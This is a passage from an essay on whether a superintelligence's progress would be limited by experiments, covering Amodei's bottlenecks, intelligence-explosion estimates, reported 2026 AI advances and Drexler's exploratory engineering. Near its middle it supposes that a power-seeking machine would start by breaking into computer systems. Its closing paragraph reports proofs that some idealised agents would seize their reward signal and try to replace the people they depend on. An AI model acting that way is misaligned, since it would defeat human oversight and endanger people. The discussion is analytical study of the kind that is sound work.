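His historical example is the Second World War, which he credits with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years. He guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. But he credits the war with too much, since Britain already had working radar stations and a German jet flew a few days before the war began. The atomic bomb is a better example, because the Manhattan Project finished it less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear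 fission. But about nine-tenths of the project's money went on building plants and producing the uranium and plutonium, which the physicists could not have done by thinking alone.

Parallel experiments and better instruments have changed biology. In a single batch of cells, researchers can now switch off nearly all of the roughly 20,000 human genes, one per cell, and learn within weeks which ones the cells need to survive. The first human genome took 13 years to read, and a machine can now read one in about a day. If Kelly had applied his argument to genetics in 1990, he would have overestimated how long people would have to keep using the machines of the time, even though he would have been right about those machines.

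Some waiting is much harder to avoid. The obvious way to find out whether a drug makes people live longer is to give it to them and wait for decades. Researchers would like a shortcut, such as a chemical in the blood that shows within months whether someone is ageing more slowly. But they would first have to establish that the chemical predicts how long people live, and similar shortcuts have gone badly wrong. Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart-attack patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Their reasoning was sensible, and they learned it was wrong only when a 1989 trial found that patients on two of these drugs were dying more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

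Anissimov's other reply is that people often fail to use what they already have. The Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, yet nobody seems to have flown one until 1783. Craftsmen made lenses at least 2,700 years ago, and the microscope came more than two thousand years later. (He also claims that India knew about inoculation for 2,550 years before vaccination, but he has dated an eighth-century text to 750 BC, so the gap should be about a thousand years.)

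In a more recent case from medicine, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed in 1986 that some researchers had linked Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers, to thick blood, while others had found that fish oil thins blood. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial in 1989 supported the idea for some patients. He made the discovery by reading, although doctors still had to run the trial.

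In 2025 a Google AI system did the same with a harder problem. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and hadn't yet published the answer. The AI proposed the same answer in two days. One of the team's earlier papers contained part of the solution, which made the AI's task easier. The team had also spent much of the decade on experiments to show that the answer was true, which the AI didn't have to do.

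### Marginal returns to intelligence

Most people who have thought about this accept that intelligence helps but isn't enough on its own. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, tries to say how much it helps. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots add little. He suggests asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and what else would limit progress.

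He lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

- The speed of the outside world, which covers cells, animals, hardware and communication with people.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few collider results to choose between them.
- Predictability, because some systems are chaotic.
- Human constraints, such as laws, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits.
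- The laws of physics, including the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation requires.

Amodei rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct laboratory work. He guesses that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is "very skeptical" that it could fit a hundred years into one, since too many experiments and new instruments would have to work on the first try. Yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are compatible because the minimum wait for a chain of experiments limits how soon results can start to arrive, but copies of the AI working in parallel could still produce an enormous number of them.

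By Amdahl's law, research can go ten times faster only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the original time. Amodei doesn't measure that share. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that a lack of ingenuity holds them back. One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He writes that people had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes.

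The real history is less favourable to him. In 1987 biologists had seen only a strange repeating pattern in the DNA of one bacterium. In 2003 the microbiologist Francisco Mojica searched databases of DNA sequences and worked out that the pattern was probably a defence against viruses, but he struggled for two years to get the idea published. Laboratory experiments confirmed it in 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012. A superintelligence might have made Mojica's discovery as soon as the databases held enough sequences, but it could not have made it from what people knew in 1987.

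Amodei argues more convincingly that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. He says regulators approved the Covid vaccines in nine months and could arguably have done it in two. Better drugs would shorten trials, but a trial of a treatment for ageing would still need a way to measure success early.

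Amodei and Kelly differ in tone, but both think that experiments set a minimum time and that AI would speed up science. Amodei estimates a speedup large enough to change most people's lives. He also notes that an AI with good values would respect laws and safety rules. The AI that MIRI fears would lack those values, so human constraints are poor protection against it. A weapon, for example, doesn't need a regulator's approval as a medicine does, though getting it to work may still take experiments.

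Lack of data can mean that nobody recorded the right thing. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in Victorian London. Farr found that people on low ground died more often and blamed bad air, but the low districts were closer to the polluted Thames. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak very well but could not have come up with the idea of a microbe in the water, because the records had no category for one.

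That underrates what people did at the time. The doctor John Snow suspected water by 1849, partly because cholera attacks the gut. In 1854 he went from door to door in districts where two companies supplied neighbouring houses, and found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by one and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the other. He got his answer without a laboratory, decades before Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes the disease. But he needed a fact that wasn't in Farr's tables, and to get it he had to know what to ask and be able to visit the houses. His work supports both Anissimov's view that intelligence makes experiments more useful and Kelly's view that somebody must still go out and look.

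### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Someone who reads about a published experiment may be unable to repeat it. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this in the early 1970s by following British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The builders were professionals and had the published descriptions, but Collins found that nobody succeeded from written information alone. Every team that got a laser to work had been in touch with someone who had already built one, though such contact did not guarantee success.

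People didn't always withhold the missing knowledge on purpose. One electrical lead in the laser had to be short, because a long one slowed the pulse of current too much, but at first nobody knew that the length mattered. People who copied a working laser kept the lead short anyway, while people who worked from a circuit diagram might not, since a diagram doesn't show wire length. Philosophers call knowledge like this tacit, because the people who have it can't fully put it into words.

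Collins later described a stranger case, in which Western laboratories tried for about twenty years to match Moscow physicists' measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. A Glasgow group succeeded in 1999, after the two groups had spent time in each other's laboratories. The Glasgow physicists learned, among other things, how to grease the thread that held the crystal, which one Russian physicist did with oil from his skin.

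An AI that had read every scientific paper would still lack this kind of knowledge, and would have to get it from people or rediscover it by trial and error. This makes a plan like Yudkowsky's, in which the machine emails instructions to strangers and everything works the first time, look even less likely to succeed.

But tacit knowledge can become explicit. Once builders understood why the lead had to be short, they could write it down, and an AI with a good grasp of electronics might have suspected the lead from the start. An AI could also watch thousands of hours of laboratory video. Once one copy of an AI had learned a knack, every copy could have it, without each having to learn it separately as human apprentices do.

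### AI research is experimental too

The need for experiments could also slow an intelligence explosion, even though improving software requires no cells or colliders. AI researchers rarely know from theory whether an idea will work, so they train models to find out, which takes expensive chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of the models it released.

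The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that anyone who predicts a long period of accelerating improvement bears the burden of proof, because progress usually gets harder. Economists have found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In chess, weather forecasting and several other fields, steady improvement has required exponential growth in computing power. Thorstad adds that a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part allows, and that chips will eventually run into physical limits.

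These facts are strong evidence against treating an intelligence explosion as the default. They don't rule one out, because chip density still kept doubling as companies hired more researchers. If AI does the research, every improvement in AI also adds research labour, so an explosion depends on whether that labour grows faster than the difficulty of making further improvements.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought measures it with a number called r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when researchers double their total effort. It is similar to the k that Yudkowsky described to Horgan, but easier to measure. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency doubles the labour available. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35%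 longer than the one before, so progress slows down. In 2025 Davidson and his colleagues guessed that r was about 1.2 but might be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave a 60% chance that full automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

A shortage of chips could prevent this. If the number of researchers grows but their computing power doesn't, they will have to wait for machines. But researchers with more time to think can check their code before running it, test ideas on smaller models, and stop failing experiments early. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. In their standard formula, if thinking and computing power count equally at the start and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited thinking would at most double the speed of progress. With an elasticity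 of 0.83, it could multiply the speed by 32, and at 1 or more there would be no limit.

Nobody knows the elasticity. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. With their simpler model, they got a value well above 1. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra thinking without extra chips is nearly useless. The same data are therefore compatible with no limit from experiments and with a very severe one. Anyone who is confident that an intelligence explosion will or won't happen is also making a confident assumption about this elasticity.

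### Has AI research begun to speed up?

Better evidence came in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that progress there had become about twice as fast, that METR guessed AI was the main reason, and that computing power for training had not started growing faster. Davidson thinks this counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps without extra chips. But it doesn't test the more moderate view that chips would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. He also worries that the benefits of some new methods appear only in very large models, so small experiments would miss them. He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

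The LessWrong member nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance explains the speed-up at all. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have helped much. Anthropic's doubling, in late 2025, may be the same one-off gain arriving later. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models. If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up at Anthropic is very weak evidence about whether AI can get round a shortage of chips.

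OpenAI then published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own computer code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Each further reduction normally takes much more computing power than the last, so one would have expected the fall to slow down.

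One possible explanation is that AI had begun to speed up AI research. A commenter on *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a more mundane one, that OpenAI had failed for about two years to make its pretraining runs larger. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use the chips it had acquired in the meantime. The figures fit this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from OpenAI's method of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

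Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

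So AI research has sped up, but probably for several reasons. A fairer way to test whether a shortage of chips slows research would be to have a company's models do most of its research while its supply of chips stayed the same, but no company has been willing to stop buying chips.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

In 2026, AI advanced much faster in mathematics than in laboratory science. We would expect this if Kelly is right that experiments are what slows a superintelligence down, because mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow.

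On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the AI solved 63% of them completely and special cases of another 27%. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which the paper roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) says that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that nothing like it had happened before in science.

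Some of these proofs also support what Anissimov wrote about people not using knowledge they already have. The mathematician Roman Sauer had a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes being stunned to find it, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick was already in print, so anyone could have used it.

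In medicine, AI has shortened the time it takes to design a drug, but most of the wait for trial results remains. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a drug against a fatal scarring of the lungs and then to design the molecule, which took about 18 months. The project began in 2019, and encouraging results from a trial in 71 patients appeared in 2025. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo. A trial that small can't settle whether a drug works, so larger and longer ones have to follow. Even if the AI had done its 18 months of work in an afternoon, the results from those 71 patients would not have appeared until about 2023.

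Robots can speed up experiments, but judging the results still takes care. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, mixed and heated powders without human help to try to make 58 materials that computers had predicted. After 17 days its developers announced that it had made 41 of them. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had made no new materials. They found that the software had mostly either misread the X-ray measurements or missed that the materials were already known in a slightly different form.

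The chemists' complaint suggests that mathematics differs from laboratory work in how easily answers can be checked, as well as in the waiting. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete check of this kind. (Someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, and nobody had when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.) AI companies can therefore train a model on a huge number of problems and mark its answers automatically. No program can reliably mark an answer to a question like "is this a new material?" or "is this an important idea?" So the burst of mathematics doesn't by itself show that waiting is what holds AI back elsewhere, because the difficulty of marking might explain just as much.

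In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their own test, AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The agents didn't have to wait for cells to grow, so Kelly's argument can't explain the result. It suggests that today's AI is limited partly by a lack of judgement, which a superintelligence would by definition not lack.

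That makes the test weak evidence about superintelligence, and it may not remain good evidence about AI for long. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with better models. They are more confident that, outside the laboratory, the pace will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They count predictions of a century's progress in a few years, such as the one in Amodei's essay, among views that often ignore such obstacles. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who included human constraints in his list. But they also criticise people who point to clinical trials as an obstacle without considering that the trials could be redesigned, for instance by doing more of the testing on computers.

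Given decades, a superintelligence might be able to do nearly anything physics allows. Expecting it to cure ageing in its first week requires believing that nearly all the waiting in biological research is avoidable, and the record of medicine so far is strong evidence against that. The claim that a superintelligence would be dangerous depends much less on biology. A machine seeking power would have good reason to start with something that doesn't require waiting, such as breaking into computer systems, where an attempt takes seconds and the machine can see at once whether it worked.

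## When has reasoning alone foreseen a technology correctly?

People have sometimes shown that a technology was possible decades before anyone could build it. Eric Drexler, the engineer who first proposed the tiny factories in Yudkowsky's scenario, uses the term "exploratory engineering" for working out from known physical law what future technology could do. Nobody has a superintelligence to experiment on, so if Drexler's method is reliable, it may be the best defence of reasoning about one in advance.

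### Drexler's rules

Drexler wants to explore "the timeless implications of known physical law", as Hanson quotes him in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias. Such work gives no dates and doesn't predict which design people will eventually use. In an appendix to his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler limits the aim to describing "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". Phoenix quotes this in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, along with one of Drexler's rules: reject any device that would need a material stronger than those that physicists know or can describe with accepted models. The essay *Theoretical Applied Science* also excludes wormholes and dramatic advances in weather forecasting, because both would require new science as well as new engineering.

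A lower bound is easier to establish than an exact prediction. Someone who only wants to prove that a bridge is possible can specify three times as much steel as the load seems to need, so the conclusion holds even if the true load is double the estimate. A builder who did this would lose the contract to a cheaper rival, but an exploratory engineer has no rivals and can leave a large margin everywhere.

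The physicist Richard Feynman left such a margin in a 1959 talk, when he argued that all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would fit on the head of a pin. He calculated that shrinking the print 25,000 times would leave its smallest dots about 32 atoms across, so each dot would still contain plenty of atoms. He didn't know how anyone would do the writing, so he offered $1,000 to the first person who shrank a page of text that much. A Stanford student, Tom Newman, won the prize in 1985. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) counts Feynman's talk among the method's successes and adds that in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the whole Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead.

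### Reaching orbit on paper

Drexler's model case is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who in 1903 published an equation for how much speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = v × ln(M / m)

Here Δv is the speed gained, v is the speed at which the exhaust leaves the engine, M is the rocket's mass at launch, and m is its mass once the propellant is used up. The natural logarithm, ln, appears because the first propellant to burn has to push the remaining propellant as well as the rocket.

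A rocket needs a Δv of about 9.4 km/s to reach a low orbit. The orbit itself accounts for 7.8 km/s, and the rest makes up for air resistance and gravity during the climb. An engine that burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. The rocket must therefore weigh e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times as much with propellant as without it. Of every 8.5 tonnes on the launch pad, 7.5 are propellant, leaving one tonne for the tanks, engines and cargo.

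That leaves very little room for error. If the tanks and engines weigh 10% as much as the propellant, the cargo can be 3% of the launch weight. At 15%, the rocket can't reach orbit even with no cargo. But a designer can stack one rocket on another and let the lower one drop away when it is empty. If each supplies half the speed, the cargo can be nearly 8% of the launch weight with the lighter tanks and 6% with the heavier ones. With two stages, the conclusion holds even if the estimate of how well future engineers will build tanks is far off.

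Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper described a rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen. Fourmilab credits him with having shown by then that a multistage version could reach orbit, but he didn't publish his work on multistage rockets until 1929. In an essay quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler explains that the engineers who studied orbital flight were confident about it because they understood how rockets work and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures that nobody yet knew how to make. The first satellite went up in 1957, on a rocket that burned kerosene instead of hydrogen.

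Others used equally well-known physics to reach the opposite conclusion. In 1926 the chemist Alexander Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, but a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. He concluded that no explosive could lift even itself into space. His figures were right, but a rocket burns most of its propellant near the ground and leaves it behind, so that propellant doesn't have to escape. Bickerton had to rule out every design but considered only one, whereas Tsiolkovsky only had to find one that would work.

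### A chain reaction and a universal machine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good grounds, because physicists transformed atoms by firing particles at them, and nearly all missed, so the beam used far more energy than the few hits released.

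Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the reactions would continue without the beam. This is the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's k, in which growth continues if each step produces more than one further step. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934.

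He didn't know of any element that behaved this way. He suspected beryllium and later indium, and was wrong about both. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, and suggested withdrawing it. That week two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, finished the paper that led to the discovery that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Within months physicists had found that the splitting releases more neutrons, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in 1942.

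Szilard had shown only that atomic power would be possible if nature contained the right sort of element, and it took experiments to find one. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power was right only about the methods he knew, and people often tell this story to show that a thinker can beat the experts. But if uranium had released too few neutrons, Szilard's reasoning would have been just as good and hardly anyone would have heard of it. Histories of foresight leave out most of the people whose predictions depended on something that was never found.

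Alan Turing's prediction rested on a mathematical proof rather than a fact of nature. In 1936 he described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. He showed how to write any such machine's table on a tape, and designed a single machine that could read that tape and do whatever the other machine would have done. Anyone who built this universal machine could therefore give it a new job by changing the tape, without rebuilding it. Twelve years later, a computer in Manchester first ran a program stored in its own memory.

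In 1950 Turing also predicted that by about 2000, a computer would be able to fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. He was right that this was possible, but it took over a decade longer than he predicted.

### Two calculations about bombs

In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that might make more of them fuse. Idle Words argues that the physicists' reassuring answer could be trusted because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions. But when Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in 1946, they complained of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and wanted more work on the question.

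They didn't know how fast the nitrogen would react, so they assumed a rate near the highest they thought possible. A fire can spread only if the reactions release energy faster than the hot air loses it, and they found that even at the assumed rate, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. This was a bound of the kind Drexler recommends, and they could trust it without knowing the true rate.

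American physicists had far more experience by 1954, when they carried out the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific. They expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT and got 15 million. Their calculations left out a reaction in one of the ingredients, which they had assumed was almost inert. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

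The designers of Castle Bravo knew at least as much nuclear physics as Teller had in 1942, so well-understood laws can't fully explain why the ignition calculation was right. The designers needed an exact figure, and any reaction they left out would make it wrong. The ignition calculation only had to show which of two rates was larger, so an overlooked reaction would have changed the answer only if its effect exceeded the difference between them.

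### Drexler's molecular machines

Drexler's own proposal is the hardest case to judge. He envisions a factory that could fit on a desk, in which vast numbers of tiny devices guide reactive molecules into place to build objects with every atom where the designer wants it. Open Philanthropy lists several startling claims from *Nanosystems*, including that factories could produce their own weight in new equipment, or at least double their capital stock, in under 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours).

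Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He made two objections:

- Fat fingers: a machine that controls every atom in a chemical reaction needs many tiny fingers, and since fingers also consist of atoms, there is no room for them all.
- Sticky fingers: the atom being moved would bond to the finger, which could not let go of it.

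Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, assemble molecules without fingers, and that his machines wouldn't need them either. In an exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley countered that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon. Drexler answered that his proposed devices were mechanical and would work without a solvent. Smalley thought Drexler was imagining that atoms go wherever a computer program sends them.

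Drexler has complained ever since that Smalley attacked ideas Drexler didn't hold. According to FEE, he calls Smalley "the leading critic of what were wrongly said to be my views". In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler said he had used the phrase "universal assembler" in a heading but had never claimed that an assembler could build everything. He also said that the first machines he envisages would uncover chosen spots on a surface so that building blocks in the surrounding liquid could attach there, rather than pick up molecules and put them down.

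Smalley, like Bickerton, was trying to prove that no design could work, but his argument would also rule out the ribosome, which does work. The ribosome doesn't show, however, that a dry factory making diamond would work. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones finds no obvious errors or broken physical laws in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, but says that many of its estimates, though plausible, are quite uncertain. A 2006 review for the American government, quoted in A Medley of Potpourri's *K. Eric Drexler* (2018), likewise concluded that people could calculate how good the products might eventually be but could not predict it "with confidence".

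In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal describes one attempt to build the machines, a collaboration that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s. They planned to finish three of their four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. The first step was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface with a tiny tip.

Their own simulations showed a problem much like Smalley's sticky fingers. When the tip touched the surface, the carbon pair bonded to both. Pulling the tip off the pair would take about 5 eV, but pulling the pair off the surface took less. With a tip containing germanium, the pair stayed on the surface in only one simulation out of five, and with silicon it never did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

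Nobody has settled the matter by experiment. The only experimental team to join the project was led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had earlier written a detailed critique of Drexler's ideas. His team gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group in the world had ever imaged the atoms on that diamond surface, so the team could not have seen whether the tip had worked. They moved to silicon and used a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch.

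Scientists have built other things at this scale. One team used a chemical arm to move a molecule from one place to another, controlling the arm by changing the acidity of the surrounding liquid. Others have made "nanocars" that can travel 300 nanometres in an hour, and folded DNA into a robot that attacks tumours in mice. Most of this work uses chemistry or biology, with few of the gears and conveyor belts described in *Nanosystems*. In 2023 titotal guessed that at the current pace Drexler's kind of factory was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. A reader pointed out, though, that two or three companies were still pursuing it.

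Such machines may still be physically possible. Tsiolkovsky also had to wait, and Drexler's first book, *Engines of Creation*, is only 40 years old. But a German rocket had reached space within 41 years of Tsiolkovsky's paper. Phoenix argued that critics who couldn't find a specific error in Drexler's work should let engineers try it. When engineers did, difficulty seeing the diamond surface stopped them, a problem that someone checking the equations would have had no reason to notice.

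### Possible, but when?

Drexler's forecasts of when his machines would arrive were much worse than his physics. According to a comment under *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, someone scored seven futurists' 1995 predictions for the next 30 years, and Drexler came last. He had expected working molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026. (Yudkowsky's dated predictions about nanotechnology were also far too early.) By 2015 Drexler was more cautious and told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, which was correct.

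Hanson, who admires *Nanosystems*, thinks the method could never have predicted when the machines would be built. He accepts that physics allows them, but points out that this is equally compatible with centuries of steady progress or millennia of slow progress. In 2013 he guessed that people had come 10% to 30% of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. (On those figures, the rest would take another 60 to 240 years at the same pace.) A reader replied that research could go much faster if machines did it.

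The same pattern appears in forecasts of AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines 95 predictions, published between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions varied about as much as the non-experts' (standard deviations of 26 and 27 years). More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

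Armstrong and colleagues explain this with research on when experts are reliable. Experts do well at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, and forecasting AI has neither feature. They also distinguish grind, which is work that only needs money and effort, from insight, which needs a new idea. People can predict fairly well how long grind will take, but not when an insight will come. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had still not proved in 2014 after a century and a half of trying.

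One of their case studies is awkward for Newport, who would rather rely on people with engineering experience. In 1955 four leading scientists, some of whom had designed computers, proposed that ten people spend a summer at Dartmouth College studying how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no experience building such machines, compared AI research to alchemy. He predicted that early successes would give way to disappointment, and explained why ambiguity in language would be so hard for computers to handle.

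Armstrong and colleagues judge that the Dartmouth group seemed more reliable, but that Dreyfus was right about the following decades. Dreyfus also suggested, however, that digital computers were near their limit and that nobody could do anything directly towards making them intelligent. That suggestion looks much worse now than it did in 2014. The Dartmouth group were wrong about how much they could achieve in a summer, but largely right that machines could do what they proposed. The machines learned to do it from huge amounts of data, instead of from the precise descriptions the group had hoped to write.

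The inventor Ray Kurzweil did better with dates. Armstrong's team split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them, allowing two extra years. The volunteers judged 42% of the assessed statements to be true or weakly true, which the team found impressive for such specific claims. In his own review, Kurzweil had credited himself with 127 out of 147, or 86%. The team advised trusting his model, which extends the steady exponential improvement of computers, more than his judgement. They concluded that every forecaster they studied was overconfident.

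### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that some forecasts are impossible. His argument, from *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), goes roughly like this:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

The second step is the important one. If people could work out today what they will discover only tomorrow, they would have discovered it today. Another philosopher, Alasdair MacIntyre, imagined somebody in the Stone Age predicting the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, that person would have to say what a wheel is, and so would have invented it.

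Popper's argument still allows several kinds of prediction. Tsiolkovsky foresaw spaceflight by working out the consequences of known physics. When physicists built a collider to look for the Higgs boson, they predicted that they would get an answer without knowing what it would be. People can also extend a trend, as Kurzweil does, or rule out perpetual motion because it would violate a law of physics. Popper himself accepted that some conditional predictions about society are possible.

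Popper's argument does apply to anyone who claims to know what a superintelligence will discover, such as a quick route to Drexler's factories. It applies equally to a sceptic who is sure that nobody will ever find a better way to approximate Schrödinger's equation. Rationalists usually reply that someone who can't predict a chess program's next move can still predict that it will win. That is true and consistent with Popper's argument. But people are confident about the chess program because it has won thousands of games under the same rules, and a superintelligence has no such record.

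### Which claims about superintelligence qualify?

The claim that superintelligence is possible comes closest to satisfying Drexler's rules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a machine could be larger and use far more power, so there is a margin. But there is no equation like Tsiolkovsky's for calculating how much intelligence a given amount of hardware would provide. The argument therefore makes it very likely that something could outthink people, but it doesn't show how far ahead it could get.

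Drexler's method doesn't predict when a technology will arrive, so anyone who claims that superintelligence is coming soon needs other evidence, such as trends in what AI systems can do.

When Yudkowsky calls his nanotechnology scenario a lower bound, he is using Drexler's term for a different kind of claim. Drexler's lower bounds describe how well a device would perform once built. Yudkowsky's scenario also requires an AI to build the device quickly, in secret and with few failures. Drexler's calculations can't support those extra requirements, even if the calculations are all correct.

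Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, and Hibbard, a computer scientist, tried to extend exploratory engineering to the behaviour of AI. They discuss AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of every possible course of action, and chooses the one it expects to bring the most reward. No computer could run AIXI, so they consider simpler versions that a computer could run in principle. Mathematicians have proved that some agents of this kind would seize control of the signal that rewards them, and that an agent that depended on people for its rewards would try to replace them with something more dependable. Hibbard also proved that a differently designed agent would not seize control of its reward signal.

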